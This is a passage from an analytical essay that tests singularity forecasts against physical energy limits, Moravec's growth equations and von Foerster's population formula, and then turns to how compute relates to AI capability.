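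Kurzweil's choice of a billion has much the same weakness as 1 MIPS per gram. He considered parity with all human brains and rejected it because he thought it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what counts as profound and does not follow from the growth curve. A factor of a million would have made his date ten doublings earlier. His level is still better than Stross's in one way, since a multiple of human brainpower is the same in any system of units, but it depends on the brain estimate. Carlsmith's central figure is a tenth of Kurzweil's, so using it would bring the date forward by more than three doublings.

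Kurzweil has since lowered the multiple from a billion to a million without changing the date. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045, but he now describes the singularity as people expanding their intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. The two multiples don't measure quite the same thing, because the earlier one compares a year's machines with all of humanity and the new one compares people with their former selves. Even so, the drop is a difference of about ten doublings, so a date calculated from the growth curve should have moved.

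## Checking the threshold against energy and physical limits

The dates for 1 MIPS per gram, 2061 at the faster growth rate and 2119 at the slower one, depend on the machines having enough power and a way to shed their heat. Physics limits how fast matter can compute, but that limit is too high to affect the forecast. The energy used by each operation is a much bigger problem.

### The most a kilogram can compute

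In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd asked how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if the laws of physics were its only constraint. Each operation requires some part of the computer to change into a distinguishably different state, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. Lloyd started from Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's result that, in quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds for such a change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second.

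Splitting the work between many processors doesn't raise this total. If a designer divides the energy among a thousand logic gates, each runs a thousand times more slowly than a single gate with all the energy would.

By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules. Doubling that and dividing by πħ gives Lloyd's bound of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The threshold of one MIPS per gram is 10^9 operations per second per kilogram, so the bound is about 5 × 10^41 times higher. At the bound, five trillionths of a gram of matter, roughly the weight of a few bacteria, would perform as many operations per second as all the planets together would at the threshold.

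Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" is a hypothetical machine, not a design. In a real computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computing. To reach the bound, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy. If it also used all the memory that physics allows in a litre, about 2 × 10^31 bits, its contents would reach 590 million degrees, which Lloyd rounds to a billion. He compares them to a thermonuclear explosion.

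The laptop would also make errors, and correcting them produces heat. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. Even then it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He concludes that it would have to run below its maximum speed.

His figure for matter with its atoms intact is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and could flip 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) explains that molecules can't go much faster because each change would then involve more energy than the chemical bonds can withstand. A quarter of a gram of such material would still meet the threshold. Nobody knows how to build it, though, and getting data in and out would also be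 a problem. At 10^12 bits per second, one pass through a memory of 10^23 bits would take thousands of years.

### Kurzweil's rock

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil makes a similar count for an ordinary rock, under the heading "How Smart Is a Rock?" He estimates that a one-kilogram rock holds 10^27 bits, or about a hundred per atom, based on an experiment that stored 1,024 bits in a molecule with 19 hydrogen atoms. The rock's electrons and magnetic fields change at least 10^15 times a second, which gives about 10^42 changes of state per second.

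If those changes counted as computation, the planets would have exceeded 1 MIPS per gram by a factor of 10^33 ever since they formed, so the threshold is meaningful only if it includes only useful operations.

A rock does not meet Sandberg's definition of a computing system, which must be able to turn one arbitrary stored pattern into another with high reliability. A user therefore has to be able to set the starting pattern, control what happens to it and read the result, and nobody can do that with the atoms in a rock. Someone could draw up a table matching the rock's successive states to the steps of a chess program only by working out the chess moves first, so the rock would do none of the computation.

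Kurzweil agrees that the rock does almost no useful work. He suggests that dropping it could calculate how long a fall takes, and rates this at perhaps one calculation per second, or 10^-42 of its capacity. He rates the human brain at 10^-26 on the same scale. He argues that engineers could organise the atoms better and get a cool computer that needs no energy, since the rock needs none. But the rock needs none because nobody is controlling its atoms or correcting their errors, and a computer made from the same atoms would need energy for both.

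### The heat from erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. *A Black Cloud of Computation* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) gives the same limit as a maximum of 3.5 × 10^13 bit operations per erg, or 3.5 × 10^20 per joule.

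An AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a processor, shows where the heat comes from. It outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate doesn't store which. But the laws that govern atoms never merge two different states into one, so the lost information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

This limit applies to the energy a computer gives off, whereas Lloyd's applies to the energy it contains and might keep. The two are easy to confuse. Sandberg quotes Landauer's joke that anyone can write a formula relating energy to time on a napkin and call it a fundamental limit, but that the trouble begins when people publish these formulas.

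Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the output determines the input. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done entirely in such reversible steps. The Toffoli gate, which is reversible, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which are still available as outputs. The computer can save its answer, then run the program backwards to return the memory that held intermediate results to its starting state without losing information.

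Reversible computing therefore has no fixed minimum of heat per operation, but it must still use energy for each bit of output it copies and each error it corrects. In Kurzweil's example, an error rate of one in 10^10 operations would reduce the energy needed by a factor of 10^10, but not to zero. Engineers have built reversible circuits that save energy, but today's AI chips don't work this way. In MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), DeBenedictis explains that once a conventional gate is down to about kT per operation, engineers can go lower only by using reversible logic.

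### How far ordinary chips can improve

A GB200 rack performs 1.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, based on its speed and power draw. If each operation had to erase only one bit, Landauer's limit would allow over 200 million times as many operations per joule.

Ordinary chips can't get close to that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a more realistic ceiling for Epoch AI. CMOS is the technology in nearly all processors, and they assumed that it would keep working as it does now, losing the energy of each switch as heat. They added up two costs:

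1. Switching transistors. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to switch reliably. A very lean circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch during each operation. With control circuits and other overheads, the number could be as high as 3,000.
2. Charging wires. Each switch also charges a short length of wire. Wires probably already use more power than transistors do, and their capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in over a decade.

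Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range, sampled from the ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much energy, so the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. That is 207 times the efficiency of an H100 and about 190 times that of the GB200 rack. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction.

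At the 40% a year that Rahman measured for leading chips, efficiency would reach this ceiling in about 16 years, in the early 2040s. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that efficiency would reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years, but it used an older, faster trend in which efficiency doubled every 1.57 years.

A ceiling on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computation can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chips had been free, the same money would have bought about 11 times as much computation, and any further gain would have required cheaper electricity or better efficiency. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's 2045 date, which requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 operations per second. With ordinary chips at the central ceiling, electricity for such a machine would cost almost $10,000 a second.

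### The power needed for one MIPS per gram

At the threshold, the solar system's machines do 2.7 × 10^36 operations per second. Dividing this rate by their operations per joule gives the power they need in watts. The table compares that power with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7 × 10^17 watts.

| Efficiency | Operations per joule | Power at the threshold, in watts | Compared with sunlight reaching the Earth |
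|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | 1.5 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 10 million times |
| Ceiling for ordinary chips (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^21 | 54,000 times |
| A thousand times better than the rack | 1.5 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 10,000 times |
| Landauer's limit, 480 bits erased per operation | 7 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 | 20 times |
| Landauer's limit, one bit erased per operation | 3.5 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^15 | 4% |

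With today's racks, the machines would use about half a percent of the Sun's total output. Supplying that power would take about 10^22 square metres of solar panels on Turyshev's figures for orbital data centres, or 20 million times the Earth's surface area. Even with a thousandfold gain in efficiency, about five times what Ho and colleagues expect from ordinary chips, the machines would need panels covering 20,000 times the Earth's surface area.

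The fourth row is calculated for a chip whose transistors all switch at Landauer's limit, which no reliable transistor could do. Each 16-bit operation is counted as 480 switches, 16 times the minimum that Ho and colleagues give for a 4-bit operation. Even this chip would need 20 times the power of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. If each operation erased only one bit, the total would still be about 2,000 times the world's electricity consumption.

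These figures undermine the dates for the threshold. If installed compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, power use will grow 1.8-fold a year from about 20 gigawatts today. By the mid-2050s it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and by 2061 it would be 80 times as much. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation that puts that point about a century away, but the calculation predates the current boom. The later date of 2119 avoids this problem because efficiency would improve nearly as fast as compute grows. But it requires efficiency to keep improving for 93 years, and in the early 2080s the trend would pass Landauer's limit for one erased bit per operation.

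With conventional computing, reaching 1 MIPS per gram requires industry on the scale of the solar system. A civilisation would first have to mine, launch and power roughly a Moon's mass of equipment. A civilisation that can do that has already been transformed, so crossing the threshold can't start the transformation.

Reversible computing is an exception to the energy argument. At one error in 10^10 operations, correcting errors at Landauer's limit would take less than a megawatt for all the computation at the threshold, about as much power as seven GB200 racks use. No known physical law rules this out. But such a machine would be about two quintillion times as efficient as today's, and computation that efficient would presumably change the world long before anyone had built enough of it to reach 1 MIPS per gram.

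### Cooling and signal delay

If all the machines in the table's first row were on Earth, its surface would have to be about 16,000 kelvin to radiate their heat away, nearly three times as hot as the surface of the Sun. If the machines were a thousand times more efficient, it would still have to be about 2,800 kelvin, hot enough to melt iron.

Moving the machines into space helps only if they spread out. Doubling the diameter of a solid ball of computers multiplies the heat by eight but the surface area by only four, so a large ball overheats unless its interior does very little computing. Sandberg also calculates that a solid sphere of diamond collapses under its own weight beyond a radius of about 9,800 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth's.

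Running a computer colder has limited benefit because it also slows heat loss. Halving the temperature halves the minimum heat from each erased bit, but it cuts the heat that a square metre of radiator gives off by a factor of 16. A forum post, *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, calculates a limit of 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second for a computer that uses the Sun's full output and runs at the temperature of the background radiation in space, about 2.7 kelvin. Its author now considers the figure a lower bound, because reversible computing could exceed it. The figure is too high for conventional computing, because a radiator at the same temperature as its surroundings loses no heat overall.

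Spreading machines out makes signals take longer. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the longest delay across a sphere of radius R as 2R/c, which is about half a second for a computer the size of Jupiter. Signals in a human brain take at most about a tenth of a second. Across a ring of machines at the Earth's distance from the Sun, a message would take nearly 17 minutes, or 1.8 trillion clock cycles on an H100.

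Communication delay doesn't reduce the total number of operations, so it doesn't stop the solar system from reaching 1 MIPS per gram, but it does restrict what the machines can do together. They could easily run billions of separate programs, but a single mind spread across the swarm would think very slowly because signals would take so long to travel between its parts.

### Self-replicating machines and molecular computers

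Physics leaves enormous room for the growth these forecasts assume, but a ceiling on computation doesn't determine how fast anyone will approach it. Lloyd called Moore's Law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". He calculated that a one-kilogram computer would reach his bound in about 250 years if Moore's Law continued, but he thought it highly unlikely to continue that long. In Kurzweil's chart, $1,000 buys 10^42 operations per second by 2080, nearly 400,000 times the whole threshold. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, $1,000 would not buy that much until the 2180s, even if electricity were free, and the physical limits are compatible with all of these dates.

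Molecular computing is one proposal for using the room. Kurzweil describes a design by the nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler that computes by moving tiny rods. The rods spring back after each calculation, which makes the process reversible. A cubic centimetre holds a trillion processors and does 10^21 operations per second, so each processor does about a billion per second. That is consistent with the switching times of around a nanosecond that Sandberg gives for such rods.

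At that density, reaching the threshold would take 2.7 cubic kilometres of nanocomputers, a cube 1.4 kilometres on a side, which is far less matter than a moon contains. But if each operation erased one bit, the cube would have to radiate its heat at about 10,000 kelvin, which no solid could survive. The design therefore depends on almost perfectly reversible computation, with very little friction or error. Nobody has built one of these computers, so its real heat output is unknown.

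Robert Bradbury's Matrioshka brain instead collects more power. It consists of nested shells of computers around a star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Nesting gets more work out of the same sunlight, but it can't produce more energy than the star supplies. Stross borrowed the idea for *Accelerando*. Ellis's *Making the Moon Compute* reproduces a passage from it in which a character wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars for such shells and complains about the solar system's "MIPS per milligram".

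Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Matrioshka Brain* that a Matrioshka brain around the Sun would have 9 × 10^18 times the computing power of the best supercomputer of the time, rated at 125 petaflops. That comes to about 10^36 operations per second, or 0.4 MIPS per gram of the solar system's planets. They found that building it would take more resources than are currently available. Today's computer racks do far more operations per joule, though at lower precision, and could reach about 200 MIPS per gram if powered by the Sun's entire output.

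Defenders propose building on this scale with machines that copy themselves. A one-tonne machine and its copies would have to double in number 66 times to match the Moon's mass. That would take five and a half years if each copy took a month to make, or 132 years if each took two years. Bacteria show that self-replication is possible, and some copy themselves in 20 minutes, but they start from ready-made nutrients. A replicator in space would have to turn raw rock into solar panels and processors, and nobody has built a machine that can do this.

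If someone did, it would be much better to forecast the date of their first working replicator than the date of the threshold. After 33 of the 66 doublings, the machines would weigh about nine billion tonnes, more than four times the world's annual steel production. The economy would already be unrecognisable, and the equipment would be only about a ten-billionth of what 1 MIPS per gram requires.

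## Testing whether the growth curve reaches a vanishing point

Exponential growth is finite on every date, so a steady hardware trend can't produce Stross's "vanishing point". Doubling times would have to keep shrinking for the curve to reach one, and Moravec worked out how that might happen.

### Computers that do the research

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) relates the world's knowledge, W, to the speed of computers, V. He assumes that each added unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor and picks units that make all the constants 1, so V = exp(W). How V grows then depends on who does the research.

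If a fixed number of people produce knowledge at a steady pace, knowledge (W) grows at a constant rate, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is ordinary exponential growth, as in Moore's Law.

If computers do all the research, and faster computers do proportionally more of it, then dW/dt = V. Substituting exp(W) for V and integrating gives V = -1/t for t < 0. Ten units of time before t = 0, the speed V is 0.1. One unit before, it is 1, and a tenth of a unit before, it is 10. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 0, when the speed becomes infinite.

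Moravec thought the most realistic case was a mixture, in which people work steadily while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(-t) - 1). This curve also becomes infinite at t = 0, but long before that it is almost exactly exponential, because people are still doing nearly all the research.

Suppose human research alone would double computer speed every two years. When computers contribute 1% as much research as people do, infinite speed is 13 years away. At 10% it is seven years away, and at 100% it is two. Computers at those three points are only 1%, 10% and 100% faster than human research alone would have made them. Decades of steady Moore's Law therefore don't rule out infinite speed within a few years, though they give no reason to expect it. A forecaster who wants early warning has to measure how much computers speed up research, because computer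 speed departs noticeably from its usual trend only near the end.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a historical objection to this kind of feedback in a mailing-list discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He wrote that computers had become enormously faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress. Before that, progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains. Hal Finney replied that computers might not yet contribute enough to make a difference. Moravec's mixed equation supports Finney's reply, because the early contribution of computers is barely noticeable in it. Under that equation, Hanson's evidence could look as strong a decade before the infinity as it did in 1998.

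Moravec himself called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent innovations, whose gains multiply. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a circuit design that doubles the number of gates on a chip together give a fourfold gain. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes more and more computation.

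He therefore tried weaker assumptions. Growth still reached infinity in a finite time when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root, or even its fourth root. When speed was only proportional to knowledge, V = W, growth was exponential and never reached infinity. But V = W² again produced an infinity in a finite time. He justified this assumption by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With people still contributing, the solution is V = tan²(t), which is infinite at t = π/2. This surprised him, because he had expected growth in that range to be mild.

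### How long the curves look alike

The gap between V = W and V = W² was hard to solve, so Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced the earlier equations with a single one:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1 at t = 0.

The equation dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n), with x(0) = 1, has the solution x(t) = (n/(n-t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. With n = 1, growth is proportional to the square of x, and x becomes infinite at t = 1. With larger n, the exponent in the equation is closer to 1 and x becomes infinite later. Even with an exponent of 1.001, x becomes infinite at t = 1,000. Only an exponent of exactly 1 gives the ordinary exponential, e^t, which is finite at every t.

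With n = 10, growth is proportional to x^1.1:

| Time, t | Exponential, e^t | Moravec's curve, n = 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.055 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 8,100 | 10 billion | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | Infinite | – |

The sevenfold gap at t = 5 would be easy to detect if forecasters knew the initial growth rate, but they have to estimate it from the same data. An exponential with a growth rate 39% higher than that of e^t stays within a factor of 1.35 of Moravec's curve from t = 0 to t = 5, while both rise about a thousandfold. That 1.35-fold difference is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips. A long, precise record would reveal the bend, but the record of installed AI compute is short and rough. It also shows no upward bend, because growth in quarterly additions has slowed since 2023.

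The equation's exact form matters as much as the data. Moravec also tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), whose solution is exp(exp(t) - 1). This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implies. It stays finite on every date. Squaring the bracketed term changes the solution to exp(t/(1-t)), which is infinite at t = 1. At t = 0.1, a tenth of the way there, the two solutions differ by 0.6%. No measurement of world computing is anywhere near accurate enough to distinguish them, so the forecast date of the infinity depends mostly on which equation the forecaster chose.

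### A population formula that reached its date

One forecast of this type has already reached its predicted date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The formula gave only 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Forscher berechneten 1960 den Weltuntergang* (2026), von Foerster picked the day because it was a Friday the 13th and his birthday.

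In most species, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster's group reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome natural hazards better and grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes this as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), where N is the population and the best-fitting k is about 1. That is Moravec's 2003 equation with n close to 1, apart from the constant. Fitted to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years, it gives

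N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 - t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The typical deviation from the data was about 7%.

The date also looked stable. Von Foerster's group calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures available to him, would have predicted a date within 300 years of theirs, Elizabeth I within 110 years, and Napoleon within 30. A forecaster might easily take that convergence as a sign that the formula was right.

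| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

Population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, yet the total didn't fall behind the formula until around 1993. The formula's growth rate in 1963 was only about 1.6%, so the real population built up a lead that lasted until the 1990s. During that time the formula did better than many experts' forecasts, as Berliner Zeitung notes, although population growth had already stopped accelerating.

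The failure would have shown up much sooner in growth rates. By the late 1970s the formula required growth of more than 2% a year and rising, while actual growth had fallen below 2%. Total computing can likewise stay on the predicted curve for years after its doubling time has stopped shrinking.

In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The demographer Dean Spears explains in the same article that the population boom came from fewer early deaths, not from people having more children. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer. The formula contained only the total number of people, so it couldn't account for either change.

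Demographers had also objected that doubling times can't shrink indefinitely, if only because a pregnancy takes nine months, as Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) recalls. They were right, but smaller families ended the acceleration first. The formula's doubling time would have dropped to nine months only in 2025, more than half a century later, with about 120 billion people alive. A hard physical limit shows that a curve must bend eventually, but it may be of very little help in predicting when.

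People still disagree about what von Foerster got wrong. The economist Javier Birchenall argues that he turned temporary demographic changes into a timeless law, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, answers that von Foerster's article was tongue in cheek and that he expected social or ecological limits to intervene. Rocha is probably right about the intention, since the article proposed ways to hold the population steady. But the curve still failed as a forecast within a few decades, even though it fitted two thousand years of data.

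The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse thinks von Foerster deliberately chose an equation that had to produce a doomsday, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026). He also thinks the way people build any model determines in advance what results it can give. This criticism is fair for every fit in this family, because when k is above zero, the data can change the date of the infinity but can't remove it.

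Researchers held a conference in Vienna to mark the day, and many of them laughed at the prediction, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). The agenda also covered AI, including the prospect of machines that improve themselves ever faster.

In the loop behind von Foerster's curve, more people have more ideas, and better ideas support more people. Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slower population growth broke this loop and cancelled the singularity, but that AI might restore it by letting money buy more researchers. Moravec's research computers would then take the place of people in the loop.

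In 2020, David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, fitted a related equation to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. He included random shocks, so his model gave a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. He didn't believe output could become infinite and took the result as a sign that the model left something out. His curve requires growth to accelerate, but world output has grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the 1960s. His fit shows that growth sped up over thousands of years, but a return to that pattern depends on whether AI restores the feedback in which higher output leads to faster growth.

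### Whether the loop would keep accelerating

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate. He cites a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18 months. He argues that claims like this are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. He gives four further reasons for doubt: ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow the whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it.

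Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find includes drug research and semiconductors. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. In semiconductors, a unit of research achieved an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971, and Moore's Law continued because companies put in far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that even a slow decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

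The semiconductor figure can be put into Moravec's equations. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Productivity fell eighteenfold, which is slightly more than four halvings, so it halved about once every five doublings.

If computers do all the research, and the amount they do is proportional to their speed, they do 32 times as much after five doublings. Half of that is lost to lower productivity, so progress is 16 times as fast as before. This means that computer speed, x, grows at a rate proportional to about x^1.8. Any exponent above 1 makes growth faster than exponential and takes the speed to infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling took two years, the speed would become infinite in less than five years.

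The measured decline in productivity would not stop the acceleration by itself. Thorstad is right that the decline compounds, but in this model research effort compounds faster. The decline would stop the acceleration only if making computers 32 times as fast failed to double the amount of useful research.

Bottlenecks could keep the loop between faster computers and faster chip research from accelerating. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest doesn't, so the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. If a tenth of chip research still required people, or experiments that run at their own pace, faster computers could never speed it up more than tenfold, and falling productivity would gradually use up the gain. Moravec's mixed equation leaves out this limit because it adds the computers'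 contribution to people's, as if neither had to wait for the other. Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends heavily on whether machines can take over all research tasks or only most of them.

Thorstad's last reason, if it is right, is the most damaging to the claim that growth becomes infinite. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

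If research ability also grew only with the logarithm of speed, Moravec's equation for computer-run research would become dW/dt = log V. Since V = exp(W), log V equals W, so knowledge would grow exponentially and speed would grow double exponentially, but neither would become infinite in finite time. Falling productivity would then slow growth, because every five doublings of speed would add the same fixed amount to research ability while halving its productivity.

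But the comparison with games is weaker than it looks. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, where each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so progress that is linear in rating is exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. More hardware can also run more copies of the same program, and the combined output of AI researchers may well grow faster than the logarithm of their number. How much faster depends on how far they can divide the work, which the game results don't measure.

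### A burst with an end

One of Vinge's critics invoked a resistive term to represent glitches, power failures and opposition from people left behind, as well as physical law. Such a term is easy to add mathematically. If growth is proportional to x², multiplying it by a factor that falls to zero as x approaches 1,000 times its starting level makes the curve level off, so it never becomes infinite.

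A growth curve with a ceiling can still rise very abruptly, and removing the infinity from the equation removes very little of the growth that people would experience. If the first doubling takes two years, this curve goes from 10% of its ceiling to 99% in about three weeks, almost exactly when the unrestricted curve would have become infinite. Real constraints would usually slow growth earlier and make the rise take longer, because factories take years to build and power stations take even longer.

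A more realistic case uses the ceiling on the energy efficiency of ordinary chips, which is about 190 times today's level and roughly 16 years away at the recent pace. Suppose bottlenecks limit AI to a tenfold speedup of chip research, and research productivity keeps halving every five doublings. Efficiency would then reach the ceiling in less than three years. Installed compute would lag well behind because the new designs would still have to be manufactured. Growth would stop at the ceiling, but a decade's worth of progress would have arrived early.

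Thorstad could accept this example, since he argues only against growth sustained over many orders of magnitude. His reasons count strongly against growth reaching infinity and against machines becoming vastly more intelligent within months, but a gain of a hundredfold or so could happen even if he is right about all of them.

### From fast growth to unpredictability

Growth can be fast and still predictable. Moravec's V = -1/t gives an exact speed for every moment before t = 0, so a forecaster who knew the equation and the date of t = 0 could predict the speed perfectly until then. Prediction is difficult because that date is not known exactly.

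Von Foerster's formula becomes gradually less reliable as the predicted infinity approaches, and the forecaster can calculate the uncertainty at each point. His date for the infinity was uncertain by five and a half years either way. For a year 55 years before that date, this changes the predicted population by about 10%. Eleven years before, the prediction could be anywhere from two-thirds of the central figure to double it. Five and a half years before, it ranges from half the central figure to infinity.

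Exponential growth has no vanishing point. An error in the growth rate matters more the further ahead the forecaster looks, but a 20-year forecast made in 2055 need not be worse than one made in 2035.

Vinge expected unpredictability because of the arrival of superhuman intelligence, a reason that didn't depend on the curve. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson complained that Vinge's idea amounted to saying that big changes will come when superhumans do. Still, Vinge's idea includes a cause for the unpredictability, while Stross's threshold does not.

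Even then, only some things would become unpredictable. People might predict some of what a far more intelligent machine does without following its reasoning. Finney pointed out that insects, whose understanding of people is often compared to the understanding people would have of posthumans, do rather well. Butterflies avoid large animals, and so usually escape human hands, while fleas and cockroaches thrive in human houses. Their built-in model of the world covers the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them.

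Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, remarked that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Passengers can still predict fairly well when one will land. Similarly, a forecaster who can't say what machines will discover or want might still be able to say that their computers will give off heat and that their messages won't travel faster than light. Future discoveries are already hard to predict, since anyone who could describe one in full would have made it. Total computing power, the quantity on Stross's axis, is one of the easier things to put limits on.

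Population remained predictable after von Foerster's formula failed. Demographers forecast it by following births and deaths separately, and the United Nations now expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The 2061 date for 1 MIPS per gram assumes that installed compute doubles every nine months until then, so it is reliable only if the change it is meant to predict hasn't already begun. If machines take over research, as in Moravec's mixed equation, the old exponential is already too low by half two years before speed becomes infinite. Computing would then pass the threshold before 2061 if materials and power allowed. If machines don't take over research, the exponential may last until 2061, but the forecaster has no reason to expect it to fail that year.

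## Getting from computation to transformative AI

Whether machines take over research depends on their abilities, which operations per second don't measure. To predict those abilities from computing speed, a forecaster has to assume that they will follow once there is enough hardware. Stross's bulletin relies on this premise, as does anyone who expects transformative AI to arrive when computation reaches 1 MIPS per gram. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

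### The case for hardware

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI performance improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. His main evidence was robot vision. A 1 MIPS computer could follow a white line, a 10 MIPS computer could track a complicated grey patch, as smart bombs did, and a 100 MIPS computer could follow a road. Faster machines also allowed better methods. Programs that read printed text looked for hand-specified parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS.

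One objection to forecasting AI from computing power was that AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990, even though computers became about 100,000 times more powerful. Moravec answered that AI programs never got the extra power. Funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS for all thirty years. Chess was an exception because computer makers lent their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved from very weak play to world-champion level.

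This is good evidence that slow hardware was holding AI back. But it counts against forecasting from a planetary average, since the world's computing power grew 100,000-fold while most AI research stalled.

The modern evidence is more precise. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get about half marks. Among models built with the same methods and data, they fitted

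C = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training and b reflects the quality of the methods. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Ten times the training compute therefore adds about 0.39 to the score. The best models' scores have been rising by 0.55 a year, so a tenfold increase is worth about eight months of progress.

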